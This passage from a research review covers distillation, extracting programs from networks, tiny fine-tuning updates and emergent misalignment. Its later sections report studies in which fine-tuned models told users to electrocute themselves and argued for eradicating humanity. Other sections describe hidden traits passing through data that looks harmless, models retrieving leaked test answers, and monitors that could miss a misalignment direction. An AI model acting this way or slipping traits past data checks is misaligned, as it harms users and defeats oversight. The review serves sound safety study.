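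This effect also occurred without compression. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a larger transformer on both tasks at once. It failed to generalize with ordinary training when it had only 25 per cent of the modulo-107 pairs, but succeeded when it learned solely from two smaller teachers. Its accuracy on the modulo-107 task was slightly below perfect because one of the teachers was imperfect.

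### Turning networks into code

A student network is still hard to read. The case for a rule is stronger if the copy is a short program, and if researchers derive it from the network's internal workings instead of fitting it to the answers. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state after each. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

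1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights using changes that leave its outputs the same, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. Group the internal states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network's updates then become lookup tables that give the next state for each state and input.
4. Search for the shortest formula that reproduces each table, and put the formulas into a Python loop.

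When the network added two binary numbers, its internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds each pair of bits and passes on the carry, as in addition by hand. Michaud and colleagues used a proof checker to confirm that this program adds binary numbers of any length. The proof applies only to the program, so the network could still fail on long inputs.

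The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of them. It succeeded on a running total modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. Either the networks used messier mechanisms for the larger moduli or MIPS missed the rule, and a failed extraction can't show which. Michaud and colleagues report that MIPS only narrowly failed on many of the tasks. In some other tasks, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS could not convert into a finite set of states.

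Two later methods extend the idea to transformers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer designed to be easy to translate into code. Each attention head learns to copy a single number from one position, and each small calculating unit takes only two numbers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary small transformers. Its method translates each network into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and then deletes as many lines as it can without changing the answers.

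| Method | Networks | Tasks | Programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Small recurrent networks, all perfect on the task | 62 | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Purpose-built transformers, whole-number tasks | 24 | 20 |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers that handled longer inputs, algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers that handled longer inputs, formal languages | 14 | 9 |
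| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers that failed on longer inputs | 6 | 0 |

Michaud and colleagues required every answer to be right, as did Zhang and colleagues, while Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

Huang and colleagues' comparison is the most informative because it links short programs to success outside the training range. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the full translation of a four-layer network had 16,201,616 lines, but three lines were enough. They found no short program for any network that failed on longer inputs. That is expected if those networks relied on heuristics, but the translation assumes that layer normalization is almost linear and may miss a program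 when it is not.

These programs are longer than their line counts suggest, because one line can contain a learned function or a grid with an entry for every pair of symbols. In the program for sorting numbers, the researchers had to work out what one learned function did by trying sample inputs. The programs often combine general steps with small tables.

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks can learn different programs for the same function. To find the larger of two numbers x and y, their network normally computed y + max(0, x − y). When they removed the calculating units, it learned to compare the numbers with attention and copy the larger one. Code derived from one network therefore may not describe another that behaves the same way.

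Language models can now do some of this translation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small game-playing network without any training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one such network, which plays a version of Breakout. Without running the network, each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were non-zero, and the network was in effect a program written as weights. When Astra read three networks trained in the usual way on new games, it worked out where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. Astra had no access to Python in that test, so the comparison isn't exact, but success on a network built from a program is weak evidence that the same method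 would work on a trained one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student network learned something its training examples didn't show, which is evidence that distillation can transmit more than the visible function. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy developed a preference for owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

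Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarizes it, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. A simple case shows why. Suppose both networks start from the same weights, and the teacher's have since moved by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that shows how the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, one step moves the student by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

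Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student may therefore pick up part of every change in the teacher, including changes that have nothing to do with numbers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a single step and doesn't guarantee that the alignment lasts through longer training.

Stanton and colleagues had found that giving students their teacher's initial random weights did not make them agree with the teacher more. The two results are compatible because the teachers in their study had moved far from those weights during training, while the teacher with the owl preference differed only slightly from its student.

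Blank and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's internal signals accounts for most of the effect. Adding that direction to an ordinary model's signals largely reproduced the teacher's influence, and removing it from the teacher almost eliminated the transfer. The hidden trait therefore has a compact description, but it mainly works for models that encode information in the same way. The shared starting weights give the numbers a meaning they would not otherwise have.

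Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in 13 per cent without it.

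Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights. They also found a far weaker effect when teacher and student had different starting weights. In models with 160 million parameters, 97 per cent of students trained by a copy of the same model favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and among those students the median increase in that animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data both differed, 19 per cent of students did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

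Part of the trait was visible in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The random numbers still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in the same 160-million-parameter models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in a second family of models. People checking the data for references to animals would have missed this signal, so a training set that looks harmless may still pass unintended behaviour to the student.

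### Abilities that stay behind

Distillation can also transmit less than the teacher contains. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. A third network, starting from random weights, learned to imitate the same outputs.

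All three now behaved alike, but they responded differently to 500 steps of training on Korean. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The researchers saw the same pattern after suppressing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Networks with nearly the same outputs can therefore contain very different abilities, and a short description of the outputs may leave out much of what the weights store.

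In practice, developers don't have a perfectly filtered model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted ability with existing unlearning methods and distilled the result into a fresh network. The student relearned the ability much more slowly than its teacher did. To save computation, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher, with weights

θ = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN,

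where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α controls the amount of damage. (This α is unrelated to the one in the distillation loss.) More damage made the ability harder to recover but required more training to repair the rest. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It was less successful on a 2-billion-parameter model, where removing hazardous knowledge also cost about 5 points on a general exam. Lee and colleagues suspect that they had repaired the model with too little data.

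Distillation selects for what affects the teacher's outputs, so these results don't show that it keeps rules and discards memorization. Multiplication could rest on a rule, but it did not transfer because the teacher's outputs no longer showed it. A memorized table of capital cities would transfer if the teacher output it during distillation and the student had enough capacity. Subliminal learning shows that even a trait nobody can see in the examples may transfer when teacher and student start from nearly the same weights.

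A smaller student might discard more, since it has less room for lookup tables. But Lee and colleagues' fresh students had the same architecture as their teachers, so the suppressed abilities disappeared because the students started from random weights, not because of their size.

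## What does it mean when a tiny update changes a large model's behaviour?

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a new task. The update can draw on everything in the original weights, so it has to supply only what was missing, whereas a student network has to fit everything it learns into its own weights. In 2026, researchers used a 26-byte update to improve a 7.6-billion-parameter language model at mathematics. The update is too small to hold a table of answers, but the original model may already contain one.

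### Description length given a model

An adapter is the small set of added weights that a method such as LoRA trains. LoRA changes a grid of weights W to

W′ = W + AB,

where A is tall and thin and B is short and wide. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, the thinnest possible A and B have 8,192 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in W.

The conditional description length of a behaviour is the number of bits needed to specify it to someone who already has the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this precise. A task T consists of a source of inputs and a way of scoring outputs. Its complexity C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that can also use a model's weights θ. The information that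 the model contains about the task is then

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

Without a language model, a program that solves 90 per cent of school maths problems would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If it could call a good language model, it might need only a few lines. If the first program has to be long and the second can be short, most of what the task requires is in the model. But a program that puts every reply in capital letters is short with or without a model, so we can't learn what the model contained from a tiny update that produces this behaviour.

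### Thirteen trained parameters

LoRA at its smallest still trains about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a version called TinyLoRA that can train as few as one. (Morris also led the study that measured capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.) It works as follows:

1. Find the two directions in which each grid W acts most strongly. Call the output directions U, the input directions V and their strengths S.
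2. Draw fixed random grids P₁, P₂ and so on, each two by two. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate them, so they add almost nothing to the description.
3. Train only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which set how much of each random grid to mix in: W′ = W + US(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ.
4. Share the same numbers between many grids.

Each trained number works like a dial that shifts many of the model's weights at once, in a direction fixed at random beforehand.

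Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school word problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four solutions to each problem and training made the solutions with the right final answer more likely. For comparison, they used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. The table shows the percentage of separate test problems the model solved after training.

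| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits, enough for about 20 three-digit answers. Training probably can't use all of that capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that more typical adapters store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would store 26 to 44 bits. The update therefore can't contain a table of answers to thousands of problems.

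### Why supervised training needed larger updates

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains a lot of information that is irrelevant to getting the answer right, such as its wording and layout. Supervised training doesn't distinguish the parts that matter, so the model has to absorb them all. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is whether each solution is marked right or wrong. Each mark holds about 0.8 bits when the model is right 76 per cent of the time, so four solutions give about 3 bits per problem. By comparison, Vergara-Browne and colleagues' compressed collection of worked maths problems averages about 76 bits per example.

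The difference in update size comes from what each training method optimises for, not from what the behaviour requires. The conditional description length depends on the shortest update that works. Reinforcement learning produced an update of 13 numbers that gives 91 per cent, so the larger supervised updates don't raise the description length.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, found such numbers with an ordinary search instead of reinforcement learning. Their program tried a setting of the dials, counted how many problems the model solved, and used the results so far to choose the next setting. In ten models from four families, the search generally matched or beat reinforcement learning when there were four dials or fewer. In one comparison, where the model always wrote its most likely next token, the search overtook reinforcement learning's final accuracy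 after an average of about 2,000 attempted solutions, while reinforcement learning used 101,000. Each attempt was marked only right or wrong, so the search had at most about 2,000 bits of feedback.

A tiny adapter can also learn from a richer training signal. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning. A student with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own solutions and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token. In mathematics, this gave rewards 10 per cent higher than training the adapter directly by reinforcement learning. The amount of information in the training signal therefore can't fully explain the supervised result. It may matter more that the student learned from its own solutions rather than someone else's wording.

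### Format, length and familiar problems

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only its style had to change. Writing out more steps is known to improve results in mathematics, and a tendency to write more could take very few bits to specify. But this tendency would only help a model that makes progress when it writes more steps.

Some of the gain may come from learning the expected format. The model scored 76 per cent on GSM8K before the update in the main experiment, but Morris and colleagues also report a pre-update score of 88.2 per cent from earlier work with a different set-up. The weights were the same, so the 12-point difference must come from how the researchers put the questions and marked the answers. With 13 trained parameters, the model scored only 3.6 points above the higher figure.

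Format explains less of the improvement on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, the average score was 40.3 per cent for the untrained model, 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 when all the weights were trained. On one set of competition problems, training 13 parameters raised the score from 30.0 to 54.5 per cent. But the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from the earlier work, so differences in testing could also explain part of these gains.

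The model may also have seen similar problems before. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen's pretraining included examples like those in the tests, although differences in architecture could also explain the gap. Earlier exposure could have helped the model learn a general method or memorize answers.

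### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after finding that 1,000 examples were enough to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions well. Others supported it by training very few parameters, or by changing only the prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all three methods as ways of writing a short program that uses the model, so the methods can be compared by program length.

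| Method | What the program contains | Length of its Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, which it puts before each question | 3,704 bits |
| Data | Compressed training examples, which it decodes and trains the model on | 2,832 bits |
| Adapter | The trained weights, usually at 16 bits each | 8,376 bits |

The total length is the script plus the compressed text or weights, not counting software libraries. The data method resembles prequential coding, because the program uses the model to decode each batch of examples before training on it. Measured by total length, most of the description of a 13-parameter update would be code, since the adapter script alone is 40 times as long as the 208 bits of weights.

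Prompts generally worked best in the shortest programs, data in mid-length ones and adapters in the longest. On GSM8K, every pretrained model scored below 30 per cent when given only the questions. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2 per cent. The script took up at least 2,800 of those bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 for information about the task. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

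Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that performance often keeps rising with more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' framework is consistent with this, because a higher target δ can require a longer program. They report the whole trade-off between length and score rather than choosing a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial.

They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. No program they tried got a randomly initialized 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6 per cent, which took a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached 58.4 per cent after pretraining, and its performance levelled off only when programs reached 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training,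 programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved either model, and SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8 per cent.

The figure of 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the space needed to list all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, greatly exaggerates the fall. The whole set of maths training examples compresses to only about 30 million bits (4 megabytes), and a program containing the compressed examples could in principle repeat the training and arrive at the same weights. The more meaningful fall is from a few megabytes at most to about a kilobyte.

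Even this smaller fall doesn't mean that the task became simpler, because post-training moved information about the task into the weights, so the program no longer has to include it. SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text, including questions based on the GSM8K training set, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result. A short program after post-training therefore doesn't show that pretraining alone had supplied the ability.

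All these lengths are upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also have no good way to estimate C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that works without a model, so they can't calculate how much information a model contains about a task. The randomly initialized model's failure is indirect evidence that the pretrained model contains a lot of information about GSM8K.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

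Fine-tuning elicits an ability if the model already had it, and teaches it if the model did not. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, since the scores of a model with a hidden ability may match those of a model without it, both before and after fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length (EDL) to distinguish the cases by how much reusable information training adds.

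Eliciting an ability a model already has can take little information, because the model only has to work out which of its abilities to use. For example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to the question "What is 2 + 2?" One example of the desired kind of answer can show the model which kind is wanted, without teaching it to add.

Donoway and colleagues expect eliciting an ability and teaching one to look different as the training set grows. Each further example adds less EDL than the last when training elicits an ability, but EDL per example rises at first when training teaches one, because the model has to learn several pieces before it can do the task. They report this pattern in models from three families, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They also tested the cause by teaching a model multiplication in one notation before measuring how much it had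 to learn for a related task. The earlier teaching cut the information required by a factor of 10 to 100, and the related task then looked like elicitation.

Small adapters also began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicited abilities, but only above 1 bit for taught ones. Lack of storage is a plausible cause for taught abilities, because that threshold is close to the measured capacity of adapters. The threshold for elicited abilities is far below that capacity, so something else must limit the adapter. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for these thresholds is unknown.

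*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, while recovering 95 per cent took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

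When the useful information has to come from the new data, an adapter's storage limits how much it can improve a model's predictions. In *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), adapters that could store 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits improved predictions by 1.1, 1.9, 3.6 and 5.8 bits. Each improvement stayed below a ceiling that depended on the adapter's storage, the information in the data and a small correction for the model's initial assumptions.

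A failed attempt to elicit an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from another model were enough to bring out strong reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse, but Morris and colleagues improved that same model with 13 parameters. The difference between the two sizes suggests that the ability was not in the 29 solutions themselves. The improvement with 13 parameters suggests that the smaller model had more ability than those solutions brought out.

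### Selecting a rule or a table

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 speeches, each 3,000 bits long after ordinary compression. An update that makes the model recite one of them only has to specify which one, which takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits plus a short script. The update is too small to contain the speech, so the words must come from the model. But the model has stored them as a table entry, which is useless for any other text.

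Now suppose the same model has also learned 1,000 general procedures, one of which adds numbers of any length. Selecting that procedure also takes 10 bits. The two updates are equally long, even though one selects a single memorized text and the other selects a rule that works on unlimited inputs. The length of an update therefore measures how accessible a behaviour is, not how general it is.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definitions cover both cases. Under these definitions, producing one fixed string counts as a task, and the task's complexity without a model is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A similar case is a short prompt that makes a model recite memorized text, as in the experiments with OLMo-2 7B.

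For the same reason, describing an ability as "elicited" identifies where it came from but doesn't establish whether it is a rule. If the model in the multiplication experiment had first memorized a table of products, later training could still have required much less information.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a case in which training brought out a lookup table of memorized answers. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of Qwen 2.5 models on tests that had leaked into their training data, and part of the gain came from retrieving those answers. Layers 18 to 20 triggered the retrieval, while later layers adapted to pass the answers on, not to store new ones. Scaling the signals of particular neurons could make a model rely more or less on the leaked answers. Disabling the mechanism removed the gains on the leaked tests but left general reasoning intact.

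An adapter's design can be better evidence than its size that a model uses a procedure. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes an adapter for Qwen3-8B, trained on computer programs of up to 20 lines. Its 65,537 parameters take up about a million bits at 16 bits each, enough to store a sizeable lookup table. But the adapter acts on each token separately, so only the model's frozen layers can carry information from one part of the program to another.

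A short update provides one guarantee about new inputs, a limit on how far accuracy can fall. Zhu and colleagues adapted the bound on errors for compressed networks to reinforcement learning, counting only the bits in the update because the original model was fixed in advance. If a model with a 208-bit update is tested on all 7,500 training problems, with many attempts at each, then with 95 per cent confidence its accuracy on new problems from the same source is at most about 10 percentage points lower. For an ordinary LoRA update of 3 million parameters, the same formula gives a limit far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. In four areas, including mathematics and programming, Zhu and colleagues' guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of what their compressed models achieved in tests.

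The guarantee holds only if the original model was fixed without reference to those 7,500 problems. If their answers had leaked into pretraining, an update of a few bits could make the model recite them. It would then do very well on the training problems but might fail on new ones.

For problems from a different source, Zhu and colleagues need a new set of labelled examples, and their formula no longer includes the length of the update. With 1,000 such examples, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, whether the update takes 26 bytes or 26 gigabytes.

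## Do learned good and bad behaviours follow the cheaper general rule?

A language model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both rules fit the training examples, but the narrower one needs an extra condition to pick out medical questions. If training favours simpler mechanisms, the bad behaviour should spread to other subjects. Good behaviour should spread for the same reason, since "be honest" is a simpler rule than a list of situations that call for honesty. The evidence is stronger for the spread of bad behaviour than of good.

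### How bad medical advice spreads

Emergent misalignment is misbehaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the training data. A misaligned answer is one that conflicts with human intentions or values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity.

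Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why models learn the general behaviour rather than the narrow one. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions.

The researchers struggled to keep the bad behaviour within medicine. They first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the misbehaviour still spread when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The general misbehaviour disappeared only when they diluted the bad advice 1 to 12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

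They succeeded only by penalizing changes outside medicine. GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as parallel examples in other subjects, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. Training then minimized

L = L_medical + β × D,

where L_medical is the loss on the bad medical advice, D is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's predictions on the other subjects, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model was able to represent the narrow rule, although ordinary training had not found it.

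With a weaker penalty, some models only appeared narrow. They gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general behaviour, but too weakly for the test to detect it.

### Comparing the narrow and general solutions

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in updates of three sizes. The smallest was a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the model's internal signals. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, whose thin grids A and B are 1 and 32 numbers wide, respectively.

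The first comparison used the definition of efficiency from work on grokking, which is the ability to reach a low loss with a small parameter norm. The researchers multiplied each trained update by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than the general solution's.

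To measure stability, the researchers replaced each set of trained weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount. If y has the same norm as x, the formula changes the direction of the update without changing its size. At every noise level and in all three kinds of update, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

In a third test, the researchers trained a model until it reached the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical examples. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the general solution. A generally misaligned model moved to the narrow solution only after the researchers added the penalty.

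These results are the closest parallel in safety research to the finding that a rule can need smaller weights than a table. However, they concern the norm and the loss, and the norm can be a poor guide to the number of bits in a description. By another measure, the general solution was the larger change: its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions. A small change to the weights produced a large change in behaviour, probably because the model already contained a broad representation of misbehaviour that the update could amplify. Given the model, the update needs little information, just as a few bits can select a memorized speech. Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

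### Training on a handful of examples

The one other way Soligo and colleagues found to produce a narrow model was to train repeatedly on very few examples. The number of examples was about 4 for a rank-1 adapter, and with 5 the model sometimes became generally misaligned. For a rank-32 adapter, the number was between 15 and 25.

This pattern resembles the critical dataset size in modular arithmetic, below which networks memorize their training pairs. A few answers take little capacity to store, and a larger adapter can store more of them. But this explanation is an inference from the numbers. The resulting models had not learned a clean rule about medicine, since they gave bad medical advice much less often than the models trained with a penalty, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

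### The cost of an imperfect condition

The general rule might be simpler, but it is less obvious why it should fit the medical examples better, since "give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical" should produce the same answers on those examples. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model applies the condition imperfectly, and that the training loss penalises rare, severe failures more than frequent, mild ones.

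Suppose the general solution gives every token of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per token. The narrow solution detects a medical question 98 per cent of the time and then gives each token a probability of 0.6. In the other 2 per cent, it behaves like the original, helpful model and gives each bad token a probability of 1 in 100,000. The narrow solution's average probability is higher, at 0.59, but so is its average loss, at 1.05 bits per token, because each token has a loss of 16.6 bits when detection fails.

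One difficulty is that language models usually recognize medical questions easily. A model could also treat doubtful cases as medical, which would avoid the worst failures without changing its answers to questions about, say, dinner guests. Another possibility is that a simple rule starts to work well earlier in training, while a conditional one works only partly for longer. That could explain why ordinary training arrives at the general solution, but not why models that had already learned the narrow one abandoned it.

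Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead ordinary training to a narrow solution. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. No schedule they tried produced a model that fitted the bad advice equally well and behaved substantially better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Both results would be expected if the general solution fits the data best, but a search over learning rates covers only a small part of what training could find.

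### Do the measurements depend on the judge?

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues point out that the resulting percentage of misaligned answers depends on the judge, the cut-offs and a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten. The percentage can also reflect a general loss of ability as well as misbehaviour.

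Comparisons between models seem more reliable than the percentages. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), two judges gave the same 100 answers average scores of 3.2 and 4.4 out of 10, but the rank correlation between their scores was 0.60. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a further stage of training reduced misalignment. Its check on more than 500,000 scored answers found that over 96 per cent of comparisons kept the same direction when the cut-off was moved anywhere between 20 and 40. The figures of 40 and 60 per cent for bad medical advice are therefore approximate. The efficiency and stability tests avoid this problem because they measured training loss, which needs no judge.

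Domingues and colleagues built a broader test with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and left out prompts on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the bad answers caused the effect rather than fine-tuning itself. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds of misbehaviour they showed, which is hard to reconcile with every model learning a single general rule.

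However, fine-tuning on good answers isn't always harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions posted online. Training on the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones. Part of the effect may occur because fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

### Length, format and distance from the training data

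Features of the data unrelated to whether the advice is good or bad can change the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused general misalignment, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse it, and further risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The difference in length therefore explains the quick and apparently lasting reversal, but not the original misalignment, which the researchers accept is real. They used one model and mostly one dataset.

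The format of the examples matters even more. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote training examples in a new format while keeping the content. In one dataset, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and it says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function called `preferred_music_style()`, and the model writes code that returns the same sentence. They also turned bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. These changes reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 per cent.

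Li and colleagues then tested whether the original model's internal signals could predict where misbehaviour would appear. They averaged the signals for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models misbehaved most on the closest prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73, against −0.07 before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from signals recorded before fine-tuning, and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation.

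A model that followed the rule "give harmful answers" would misbehave about equally everywhere. Li and colleagues found no consistent link between misbehaviour and distance when they instructed models to act evil or put eight evil answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore produced a less general behaviour that appeared across a wide range of advice and conversation but weakened with distance from the training data. The gap between 60 per cent on medical questions and 40 per cent on general ones also fits this pattern.

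The results also limit a claim by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found very similar directions for bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated ones for bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Their model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. A monitor for one of these directions could miss the other.

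The narrow medical rule is still less efficient than a broader one in the experiments that compared them. But the broader rule covers the kinds of question that the model already represents similarly, and the data's format affects which questions those are.

### Does good behaviour spring back?

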